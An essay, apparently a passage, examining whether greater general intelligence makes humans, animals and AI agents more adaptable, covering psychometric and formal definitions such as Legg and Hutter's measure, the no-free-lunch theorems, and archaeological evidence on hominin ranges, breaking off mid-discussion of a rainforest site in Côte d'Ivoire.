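# Does greater general intelligence make an agent more adaptable across environments?

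## What does it mean to say that intelligence makes a creature adaptable?

Humans are unusual in that a single species lives in extreme deserts, in tropical rainforests and on Arctic tundra. Each of these places also has other animals, whose bodies often suit it far better than a human body does. In his essay *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd mentions desert rodents that conserve water so well that they never need to drink, forest primates that cross the canopy without touching the ground, and musk oxen whose hair and fat carry them through the winter above the Arctic Circle.

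The usual explanation for why humans can live in so many environments is that their big brains make them intelligent enough to work out how. This suggests a more general claim, that any creature or machine with more intelligence would cope with more environments. Psychologists, biologists, anthropologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all studied parts of this claim, but they use both "intelligence" and "adaptable" to mean different things.

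### Three uses of "general intelligence"

General intelligence, in the broad sense, is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. A bird that is exceptionally good at remembering where it hid its food, but has no other special talent, has a narrow skill. Researchers have defined the broad capacity precisely in at least three ways.

Psychologists start from differences between people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and a statistical technique called factor analysis can summarise that tendency in a single variable, *g*. According to a review, *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), *g* typically accounts for around 40% of the variation in human test performance and predicts school achievement, job performance, health and survival. But *g* describes the group of people tested and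 does not measure how general any one person's abilities are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that test designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, because such questions reveal no differences. If everyone were identical, there would be no differences to summarise and therefore no *g*, even if each person could learn anything.

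To compare species, biologists give similar tasks to several of them and look for some that do better across the board. Burkart and colleagues call the resulting factor *G*, to distinguish it from *g*, the factor found among individuals of one species. In one analysis they review, Deaner and colleagues pooled results from 24 groups of nonhuman primates on nine kinds of experiment and found that the great apes outperformed all the others. Mice show a well-replicated *g*, which means that some mice consistently do better than other mice, but this gives no reason to rank mice above or below monkeys. Banerjee and colleagues think human *g* comes from a shared set of mechanisms, but they caution in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (2009) that the correlations across primate species may not. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues go further in *General intelligence does not help us understand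 cognitive evolution* (2017), arguing that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait of minds, so it cannot explain how minds evolved.

AI researchers need a definition of intelligence that applies to agents outside any species or natural population. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think this kind of definition conflates capability with generality. Capability is how difficult a task an agent can manage, and generality is whether it can manage all the tasks up to a given difficulty or only some of them. A savant can be very capable but not at all general, while an assistant that could do every simple chore and nothing harder would be general but not very capable. When they measured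 humans, other animals and AI systems, capability and generality did not always go together. "More intelligent" can therefore mean "able to do harder things" or "able to do more kinds of thing", and a creature that gains only the first might not be able to live in any more places.

### What "adaptable" could mean

Adaptability is the capacity to do well in environments other than the present one. People who call humans adaptable usually mean breadth, the number of environments in which a species or agent can live.

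Experimenters more often measure speed, or how fast performance recovers after a change. For example, in a reversal-learning task, an animal learns that one of two objects hides food, the experimenter switches the food to the other object, and the score is the number of trials before the animal chooses correctly again. Success is a separate question, because a creature that learns quickly may still die. A creature succeeds if it survives, or keeps performing, after conditions change. Survival is the plainest test of success, and *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* compares it with test scores.

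These measures need not agree. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) remark in *The cultural niche* that chimpanzees solve problems that baffle monkeys, and that monkeys are geniuses compared with opossums. The remark is an aside and not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, the less intelligent animal lives in the wider range of habitats. The Virginia opossum lives from Costa Rica to southern Canada, in tropical forest, on farmland and in suburbs with snowy winters, while wild chimpanzees live only in equatorial Africa. The opossum is therefore more adaptable if we count habitats, though the chimpanzee would probably do better on a new puzzle. Neither measure tells us which of them would survive a move to a continent new to both.

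### Individuals, cultures and genes

The verb "adapt" is also ambiguous, because it covers processes that run at very different speeds. An individual adapts within a lifetime by learning or inventing something. A population's culture changes over generations as people copy and alter one another's tools, knowledge and customs. A population's genes change through natural selection. Boyd observes that cultural adaptation is extremely fast compared with genetic adaptation, though it may look slow to someone living through it.

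There are Arctic examples of all of them. When firearms reached West Greenland, Inuit hunters found that they could not pick up and aim a gun before the kayak veered off course. Boyd and colleagues report that in 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which did not help. He then fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of the rudders on European ships, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. This was individual adaptation, and not very successful. Younger hunters copied him badly and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. The rudders worked in that position, and the hunters could shoot from their kayaks. The keel took its modern form after another fifty years of small improvements, so it depended on copying, accident and gradual refinement as well as on Reimer's experiment.

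Genetic changes also helped people live in the Arctic, though perhaps not very much. Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, accepts that changes in body shape and skin pigmentation may have helped the Inuit settle at high latitudes, but gives far more weight to parkas, kayaks and harpoons. Boyd and colleagues disagree with him on much else, but they also hold that local genetic change played only a small part in the spread of humans.

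In other animals, genetic adaptation can look like intelligence. A digging wasp measures a hole before it places a larva inside with some prey, which looks like planning. But if something interrupts the wasp partway through, it has to start the whole sequence again. Burkart and colleagues use this example to distinguish intelligent behaviour from behaviour that only appears intelligent. The routine suits the wasp's normal circumstances very well, and the individual wasp need not have learned any of it.

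### The argument from human range

The everyday explanation of why humans live everywhere can now be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Humans are the most generally intelligent species.
2. Humans occupy the widest range of environments.
3. Humans occupy that range because of their intelligence.
4. The same relation holds for agents in general, so more intelligence would bring more adaptability.

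In its strongest form, the argument includes the claim that intelligence produced the fur clothing and inherited know-how that let people survive an Arctic winter. This answers the obvious objection that people survive because they have these things, not because each of them is clever.

Pinker gives the best account of how intelligence could make a creature adaptable. Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, comes from an organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals have to evolve countermeasures over many generations. Humans can reason about cause and effect to devise a trap or a way of removing a toxin within a lifetime, far faster than the prey can evolve a new defence. Language and cooperation make each discovery more valuable, because one person's solution can serve everyone.

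He illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon. The hunters recognise an active burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else, and fill it with smoke by burning crusty material from old termite nests. They seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man pushed a knotted vine down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the vine was. They dug there and found the armadillo on the first try.

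Hunting of this kind depends on understanding causes, and every environment has causes that can be understood. Pinker therefore defines the human way of life by the opportunity that any environment offers to a creature that can model how it works, rather than by temperature, altitude or habitat. This also makes it tempting to extend the claim to agents in general and infer that, if reasoning works everywhere, a better reasoner should do better everywhere.

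His view, known as the cognitive niche, is that humans spread mainly because individuals can reason out solutions to new problems. Language and cooperation help by pooling what those individuals discover. Boyd and colleagues defend the rival view, known as the cultural niche, that humans spread mainly because they learn from one another and so inherit solutions that no individual could invent. A person can use such a solution well without understanding why it works. The armadillo hunt fits either view, since by Pinker's account the hunters got some of their know-how from earlier generations and improvised some of it on the spot.

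It is also unclear whether intelligence or culture came first. *The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced human cognition evolved as a consequence of selection for passing culture on efficiently. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes a possible loop in which reliance on social learning favours genes for better learning, which in turn increases reliance on culture. If either proposal is right, culture also helped produce intelligence, and a highly intelligent agent with nobody to learn from would lack that cultural influence.

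### What evidence bears on each premise

The claim that humans are the most intelligent species probably needs no evidence in the case of adults. Even Boyd and colleagues, who are critical of the argument, think it likely that the average human is smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. The evidence from young children is more mixed. Herrmann and colleagues gave sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and causality, but they were clearly ahead of both apes on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. Children of that age are a poor guide to adults, but it is suggestive that they already led in the social tasks and not yet in the physical ones. Researchers also dispute whether species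 should be ranked on a single scale. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) lists the practice among its concerns about the research on *g* and *G*.

The claim about range concerns breadth, and we can settle it with evidence from archaeology and zoology. Boyd and colleagues report that by 5,000 years ago people lived in virtually every habitat on land except Antarctica and some islands in Oceania, a larger range than that of any other land vertebrate. This doesn't show that people adapted quickly, since by Boyd's reckoning about twenty thousand years passed between their departure from Africa and the first settlements on the Arctic Ocean.

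The premise that intelligence explains the human range is much harder to test. There is only one species like ours, and Pinker concedes that this rules out the statistical tests a biologist would normally run. Boyd and colleagues instead compare how two abilities vary across species. Cognitive flexibility varies by degrees from opossums through monkeys to chimpanzees, yet none of these animals comes close to the human range. The capacity for cultural learning, by contrast, differs sharply between humans and even their closest relatives, so it more easily explains a sudden jump in range. I think this is good evidence but not proof, because intelligence might have little effect on range until it passes some threshold.

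Generalising to all agents requires evidence from outside our species, or at least from differences among humans. Burkart and colleagues note that, across bird species, the rate of inventing new behaviours correlates with brain size and with success in colonising new places. Studies of how people with different test scores cope with changing conditions are also relevant to the premise, as are tests of AI systems on unfamiliar tasks. Even a well-established correlation among existing creatures would not show whether the relation continues above the human level or flattens out.

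### Where the meaning of "intelligence" shifts

The argument is valid only if "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. A simple check is to substitute each meaning in turn into every premise.

If "intelligence" means *g*, then "humans are the most intelligent species" has no clear sense, because *g* is a measure for comparing people with one another. The success of high scorers at school or at work also could not show why humans live in more places than chimpanzees do, because the causes of differences within a group need not explain how that group differs from another.

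Under Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, the claim that greater intelligence makes agents in general more adaptable is safe only because it is nearly true by definition. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then calling humans the most intelligent species comes close to saying that they do well in the most environments, which is the fact that their intelligence was supposed to explain.

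The remaining option is to define intelligence as the cognitive capacity of a species, measured by something other than its range. The argument is then empirical and could be wrong. It is also weaker, because it generalises from a single remarkable species to every possible agent. It seems stronger when someone shifts between senses of intelligence, comparing species to rank humans first, citing studies of *g* to show that intelligence is beneficial, and then relying on a definition meant for agents to make the general conclusion seem certain. Even if each statement is true in its own sense, the conclusion does not follow.

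The argument also moves from evidence about a species to a conclusion about a single agent that faces many environments. The human species lives in the desert, the rainforest and the Arctic, but hardly any individual has lived in all three. An Inuit seal hunter and a Yanomamö armadillo hunter each know one habitat extremely well, and the human range combines those of many such populations. To support the conclusion, someone would have to show that a person who grew up in one habitat could manage in another by intelligence alone, without help from the people who already live there.

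## Is the link between intelligence and adaptability true by definition?

The link is true by definition in some senses of "intelligence". Psychologists defined intelligence partly as adaptation early on, while they were still unsure what their tests measured. William Stern, the German psychologist who introduced the intelligence quotient, called intelligence "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life". David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used intelligence tests, included dealing effectively with the environment in his definition, along with purposeful action and rational thought.

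### Definitions that contain adaptation

In the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Colvin quoted Stern's formula without naming him and objected that if intelligence is adaptation to the environment, then ants, bees and wasps have plenty of it, because their instincts suit their surroundings very well. He preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn. Rudolf Pintner, also a contributor, kept adaptation but tied it to "relatively new situations". For him, adapting to these meant breaking old habits and forming new ones easily and quickly.

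Defining intelligence as adaptability may still be too broad. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points to tardigrades, microscopic animals that survive freezing and high pressure, and to viruses that infect several host species. Both adapt well, but hardly anyone calls them intelligent.

The AI researcher Pei Wang avoids some of these cases by adding conditions. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *A General Theory of Intelligence* narrows this to adaptation driven by experience, which excludes the wasp's inherited routine. Chen reports a survey of researchers and engineers in which 56% accepted Wang's definition, a higher share than for any of the eight alternatives. But as Chen explains it, adaptation in Wang's sense depends more on effort than on outcome. A system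 that makes the best use of its limited knowledge counts as intelligent even if it fails, so this definition does not guarantee success in a new environment.

Robert Sternberg, a psychologist and long-standing critic of conventional intelligence testing, ties intelligence to outcomes. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) distinguishes what the tests measure from "adaptive intelligence", the kind that serves biological adaptation. Cockroaches are a difficult case for this definition because they have lasted roughly 300 million years. Sternberg responds by widening "adaptation" to include changing the environment and seeking out a new one, which cockroaches do much less than humans.

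Sternberg then applies the definition to humans. People clever enough to build modern industry have also heated the climate and polluted the air, and he cites an estimate that air pollution causes 4.2 million deaths a year. He grants that the cause may largely be greed or short-term thinking rather than a lack of general intelligence. But he argues that this behaviour still shows a lack of adaptive intelligence, which by definition requires behaviour that helps the species or its genes to survive.

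### Why a definition cannot be evidence

Sternberg's claim that adaptive intelligence promotes survival is true by definition, because he does not call behaviour adaptively intelligent unless it promotes survival. Suppose a brilliant mathematician moves to a remote fishing village and cannot cope. Anyone who defines intelligence as adaptability has to conclude that she was less intelligent than she seemed. If she had coped, they would have counted that as confirmation of her intelligence. Either outcome fits the claim that intelligent people adapt, so neither is evidence for it.

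The definition also rules out intelligence as the cause of success across environments. In *Universal Intelligence*, which formalizes their informal definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning. They allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. The causal question is therefore which capacities produce success in many environments, and reasoning is only one candidate.

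Under other definitions, intelligence doesn't guarantee adaptability. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as a general capability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn quickly. Someone could have all of these abilities and still fail to survive in the Arctic, so the claim that such people adapt better is worth testing.

Defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure is an overcorrection. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, call this definition circular too, and add that researchers who want to get beyond IQ often check their new instruments against the old tests. Ordinary tests also measure adaptability only indirectly. Colvin pointed out that vocabulary and arithmetic questions test what people have already learned, which indicates their ability to learn only if everyone had the same opportunities.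 If test scores do predict how people cope with change, that is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the definition.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The most exact version of the definitional link is the formula in *Universal Intelligence*. It gives every possible agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V, where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E

The agent, π, can be any rule that selects the next action based on the history so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a player who learns will notice after a while and change the guess.

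V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in any environment to at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The set E contains every environment that meets this condition and that a computer could in principle simulate, including environments that behave randomly.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program halves that weight.

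Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well, on average, in environments weighted this way.

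Legg and Hutter claim only that a more intelligent agent does better on average across environments. They describe a game in which a questioner offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. Saying "yes" wins the note and saying "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but the questioner, as planned from the start, shoots anyone who does so. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they likewise accept that an intelligent agent may not be the best in any particular environment, especially before it has had time to learn.

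The measure penalises narrow skill. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI would score highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

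### A worked example

An agent can score higher on this measure without succeeding in more environments. For example, three imaginary environments with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits have weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A does very well in the simplest and badly in the other two, while agent B does moderately well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | A's contribution | B's contribution |
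|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0625 |
| Most complex | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Total | | | | | 0.253 | 0.203 |

A is the more intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's formula. If the three environments were weighted equally, B would score higher, with an average reward of 0.5 against A's 0.4. If an agent needs a reward of at least 0.4 to survive, B can survive in all three environments, but A can survive in only one, despite its higher Υ.

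The same thing can happen in the full measure, which has infinitely many terms. The weights add up to no more than 1, so beyond a certain complexity all the remaining environments together have almost no weight, and an agent's performance in them can barely change its total. Legg and Hutter can rightly say that an agent with a very high Υ must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But if two ordinary agents are compared, the one with the higher Υ doesn't necessarily cope with more environments.

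A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, either. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment that has a long description but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the machine it is written for. Changing the machine alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits, since a program for one machine can run on another with a translator in front, but even a few bits can change which agent scores higher. Suppose a second machine reverses the complexities in the example, so that A's best environment now has a K of 5 and its worst a K of 2. A's total falls to about 0.078, B's stays at 0.203, and B becomes the more intelligent agent, although neither agent has changed.

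Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness (2011) faced the same problem when they built a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic instructions, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent earned. Short programs appear more often in a random sample, so the average already gave them more weight. Legg and Veness concede that no reference machine is the natural one and that the choice can significantly affect the results. A machine that resembled the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one that resembled Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules.

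A very simple machine, like the one Legg and Veness use, gives more weight to small abstract puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. They suggest that a complex machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count in proportion to how likely an agent is to meet it. This would bring the measure much closer to adaptability in the everyday sense. But the designer would then have to decide how likely the agent is to be in a desert or on an ice sheet, and the ranking of agents would depend on that decision.

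Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's framework takes both the environment and the goal as given, so an agent can discover how its environment behaves but cannot change it. The objection about the environment is only partly fair. In the formula, the environment's responses depend on everything the agent has done, so an agent that builds a shelter can be warmer afterwards, though it cannot change the underlying rule that connects building with warmth. The objection about goals is harder to answer, because Legg and Hutter do assume that something already determines which outcomes count as rewards.

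### Defining intelligence by how efficiently an agent learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles to test machines on unfamiliar problems, proposed a different definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. He objected to measuring skill alone because a developer can produce a high level of skill by building the solution in or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. If one player masters a game in an afternoon and another needs the equivalent of a thousand years to reach the same level, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

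Legg and Hutter partly disagree. Their measure rewards agents that learn quickly from data, but they see no reason to penalise an agent for using a lot of computing power. They point out that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They even accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Such a table would have acquired no skills by Chollet's standard, because all its competence was there from the start.

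Chollet's definition still makes part of the link true by definition, because an agent that is more intelligent in his sense needs less experience to learn something new of comparable difficulty. The definition leaves open whether the agent can survive until it has learned, or will ever meet the experience it needs. Chen compares the idea to the way people call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing many facts. In a habitat where eating the wrong berry is fatal, however, existing knowledge might be more useful than fast learning.

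### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided neither tries the same option twice. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning from examples. Some critics conclude that general intelligence is impossible, since an agent must lose on some problems whatever it gains on others.

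A simple example shows why the theorems hold. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster sees two days and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. If all eight are equally likely, the third day is as likely to be wet as dry, whatever the first two were. A forecaster who always predicts that the third day will match the second is right in four of the eight cases, and so is one who always predicts a change or one who ignores the first two days and always predicts rain. Experience doesn't help here because the weather on past days has no connection with the weather on future ones.

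Now suppose that the weather comes in long spells, so that only three wet days or three dry days can occur. The forecaster who expects more of the same is then always right, and so does better than the one who expects a change. The theorem no longer applies, because the sequences are no longer equally likely. Legg and Hutter make the same point in reply to Bruce Edmonds. Their measure does not weight all environments equally, so the standard theorems do not apply to it. They accept that someone might prove a more general limit on computable agents, but in 2007 they knew of none.

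Most of the problems the theorems average over are patternless, unlike any environment an animal has had to live in. Deserts, forests and tundra differ, but in all of them objects fall, fire burns and animals leave tracks. An agent that can exploit these regularities can be good at many things at once. The theorems still rule out an agent that is better than every other on all conceivable problems. They also imply that broad competence depends on assumptions that happen to suit the world, and the same assumptions would mislead the agent in a different kind of world.

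### Must an adaptable agent understand causes?

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proved roughly that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes to that environment, and that the closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model must be.

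Suppose a forager goes to a distant hill whenever certain birds gather there, because the berries are usually ripe at the same time. Rain both ripens the berries and attracts the birds, so the birds are a good guide as long as nothing changes. But if hunters scare the birds away, a forager who relies on them stays at home and misses the berries, and if someone puts out food for the birds, he makes the trip and finds no ripe berries. To choose well in all these situations, he has to go by the rain rather than the birds. An observer who saw his choices under enough different changes could work out what causes what. The proof similarly shows how to reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions.

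The result depends on several assumptions. Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a network of causes and effects, and a change as an intervention on part of that network. The range of changes has to be large, and the agent has to be told which change has occurred. No single policy can be best under all the changes, because the agent could then ignore them and still succeed. The main proof covers only decisions that do not affect the other variables that determine the reward. The forager's trip meets this condition, since walking to the hill does not ripen the berries, but farming or building a fire would not meet it. The theorem holds for almost all environments of this kind, except in rare cases where different causes cancel out exactly.

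This gives some support to Pinker's view that humans can live anywhere because they reason about causes. But the theorem concerns what a very adaptable agent must know, not how it came to know it or how intelligent it is. A causal model that was inherited or taught would satisfy the theorem as well as one that the agent worked out alone. The theorem also does not apply to a hunter who follows a good rule in the one habitat for which his ancestors developed it, because he may never face the range of changes that would expose his ignorance of why the rule works.

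### Is human intelligence general at all?

The argument from human range depends on human intelligence being general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, denied this in a podcast interview in December 2025. He said that general intelligence does not exist and that humans are highly specialised. In his view, humans seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about. He gave chess as an example of a task that people do poorly compared with machines.

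Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He acknowledged that people play chess imperfectly, but found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and airliners.

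LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said the person would be hopelessly inefficient at the vast majority of problems. He also argued that a brain with a finite number of connections can carry out only a vanishingly small share of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, and a visual task assigns "yes" or "no" to every pattern of a million signals, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.

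LeCun developed the position with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that "artificial general intelligence" is a poor name for a machine that can do what humans do, because humans are not general. They propose instead to aim for a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also acquire useful skills that people lack. Adaptability remains central to their account even though they drop the word "general".

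LeCun's calculation is sound, but it has the same limitation as the no-free-lunch theorems. Almost all of those visual rules are arbitrary lists of patterns, and an animal loses nothing by being unable to learn them. Hassabis's argument has the opposite weakness, because what a brain could learn with unlimited time is little evidence of what a person can learn when they have to find food before winter. Both men accept that humans can learn a great deal and that any finite mind is specialised to some extent, so little of their dispute is about what people can do.

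The range of environments matters when we generalize from humans to other agents. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score on their measure of intelligence. They noted that much of the brain deals with information from the human senses, and thought people might do no better than some learning algorithms across all computable environments. Humans may therefore live in so many places partly because those places are alike in ways that suit human minds. A machine that could solve much harder abstract problems, but lacked the assumptions about objects, animals and people that humans bring to every habitat, might cope in fewer of them.

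## How wide is the human range, and when did it widen?

If adaptability means breadth of range, humans are more adaptable than any other land vertebrate. Boyd and colleagues report that even the most widespread birds and mammals have substantially smaller ranges, and they know of only one other land mammal, a rodent, that reached Australia. Comparing humans with extinct hominins, the relatives on our side of the split from chimpanzees, is more difficult.

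Recent finds show that other hominins lived in harsher places than Boyd and colleagues described in 2011, and that our own species was using difficult habitats long before it spread across the world. In the 2011 account, earlier hominins never got beyond Africa and the temperate parts of southern Eurasia, while modern humans left Africa between 60,000 and 50,000 years ago and spread almost everywhere. If one species had suddenly overcome limits that held back all the others, it would make sense to look for something only that species had, and intelligence would be an obvious candidate.

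### How to tell who lived where

To show that a species lived in a desert or rainforest, archaeologists have to establish which species was there, when, and what the landscape was like at the time. Bones and teeth are the best evidence of the species, and proteins or DNA can sometimes identify a fragment too small to recognise. Many sites have only stone tools, so archaeologists infer which species made them from their age and location.

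Radiocarbon dating reaches back only about 50,000 years. For older sites, researchers often date the sediment by estimating when its quartz grains were last exposed to daylight. They reconstruct the landscape from animal bones, pollen, leaf wax and phytoliths, which are microscopic grains of silica that form inside plants. These methods can show that people were there, but it is much harder to tell whether they stayed all year or only passed through in a good season.

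### *Homo erectus* in dry country

*Homo erectus* was the first hominin known to have left Africa, and had reached Spain, Georgia, China and Indonesia by a million years ago. The archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart reviewed the evidence in 2018 and concluded that the species kept to mixtures of forest and grassland. They found no reliable evidence that it lived in the rainforests of Southeast Asia (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, *Homo Sapiens Developed a New Ecological Niche*).

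*Homo erectus* lived in semidesert a million years ago, according to a study led by Julio Mercader. His team used plant remains, animal bones, traces of fire and climate simulations to reconstruct the landscape at Engaji Nanyori, in Tanzania's Oldupai Gorge (Griffith University, *Human ancestor thrived longer and in harsher conditions than previous estimates*, 2025). The area was mostly dry shrubland, and *Homo erectus* repeatedly returned to places where rivers and streams supplied water. This extends the known range of the species but doesn't show that *Homo erectus* could live far from water.

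Hominins at Olduvai Gorge were already using varied habitats two million years ago. *Earliest Olduvai hominins exploited unstable environments ~ 2 million years ago* reports that they used fern meadows, woodland, burned ground, lakeside palm groves and extremely dry steppe at various times over 235,000 years. Their stone tools hardly differed from one habitat to another, so they probably didn't cope with the changes by making a new kind of stone tool for each place.

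In *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions*, Timmermann, Yun and colleagues (2022) estimated where the climate would have suited five groups of hominins, including *Homo sapiens*, which isn't necessarily where they lived. They simulated the climate of the past two million years, matched 3,245 records of fossils and tools to the conditions at each place and time, and mapped where else similar conditions had existed. *Homo erectus* had the most extensive suitable habitat of the five. *Homo sapiens* appeared best equipped for dry conditions, but the study used only Eurasian sites for *Homo erectus*, so its presence at Oldupai, in Tanzania, could not count as evidence that it tolerated them too.

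### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Roberts and Stewart concluded that Neanderthals hunted many kinds of animal in forests and grasslands from temperate northern Eurasia to the Mediterranean. Some other researchers have seen Neanderthals as specialists in the cold, because of the shape of their faces and their hunting of mammoths and other large animals.

The Denisovans, a sister group of the Neanderthals, are a more serious problem for the 2011 picture. Geneticists first identified them from DNA in fossils at Denisova Cave in southern Siberia. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* describes the cave as the only site where Denisovans, Neanderthals and modern humans are all known to have lived.

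Denisovans also lived at Baishiya Karst Cave, 3,280 metres up on the north-eastern edge of the Tibetan Plateau. A jawbone from the cave is at least 160,000 years old. *Middle and Late Pleistocene Denisovan subsistence at Baishiya Karst Cave* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rib fragment from a layer between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. The fragment was too small to identify by eye, but its proteins most closely matched those of a Denisovan with a known genome.

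Xia and colleagues also examined more than 2,500 animal bones from the cave, mostly from wild sheep and goats. Of those they could identify, 19% had cut marks or other signs of butchery, while under 1% showed damage by carnivores, so hominins probably brought in most of the bones. They think Denisovans lived there from about 167,000 to 40,000 years ago. The oldest layers contained no hominin bones or DNA, so the early part of that range depends partly on chemical similarities between the jawbone and the animal bones in those layers. The surrounding basin may have been an unusually dependable source of food, and Denisovans may have inherited some physical adaptation to altitude.

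Remains of Denisovans, or probable Denisovans, have also been found in a cave in tropical Laos and on what is now the seabed off Taiwan. Denisovans lived in Siberia, Tibet and the tropics, so they were clearly not confined to the temperate south of Eurasia.

### When *Homo sapiens* widened its range

Until recently, the oldest secure evidence of people living in African rainforest was about 18,000 years old. In *Humans in Africa's wet tropical forests 150 thousand years ago*, Ben Arous, Blinkhorn and colleagues (2025) used evidence from a single site to push this date back by more than 130,000 years. An Ivorian and Russian team had dug up stone tools at Bété I, near Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, between 1982 and 1993. Ben Arous and colleagues found the old trench in 2020, cleaned it and took new samples. Quartz grains from the level of the deepest tools were last exposed to daylight about 146,000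 years ago, give or take 9,000. Trees and shrubs accounted for at least 82% of the phytoliths in every sample they examined. One sample also contained flower fragments from oil palm and a rainforest tree, which had probably fallen there.

Nobody can repeat the work, because the tools disappeared during the 2011 civil war and quarrying has since destroyed the site. The toolmakers' identity is also uncertain. Ben Arous and colleagues attribute the tools to *Homo sapiens* because of their age, but *The shaping of human diversity* points out that nobody knows when Africa's other hominins died out.

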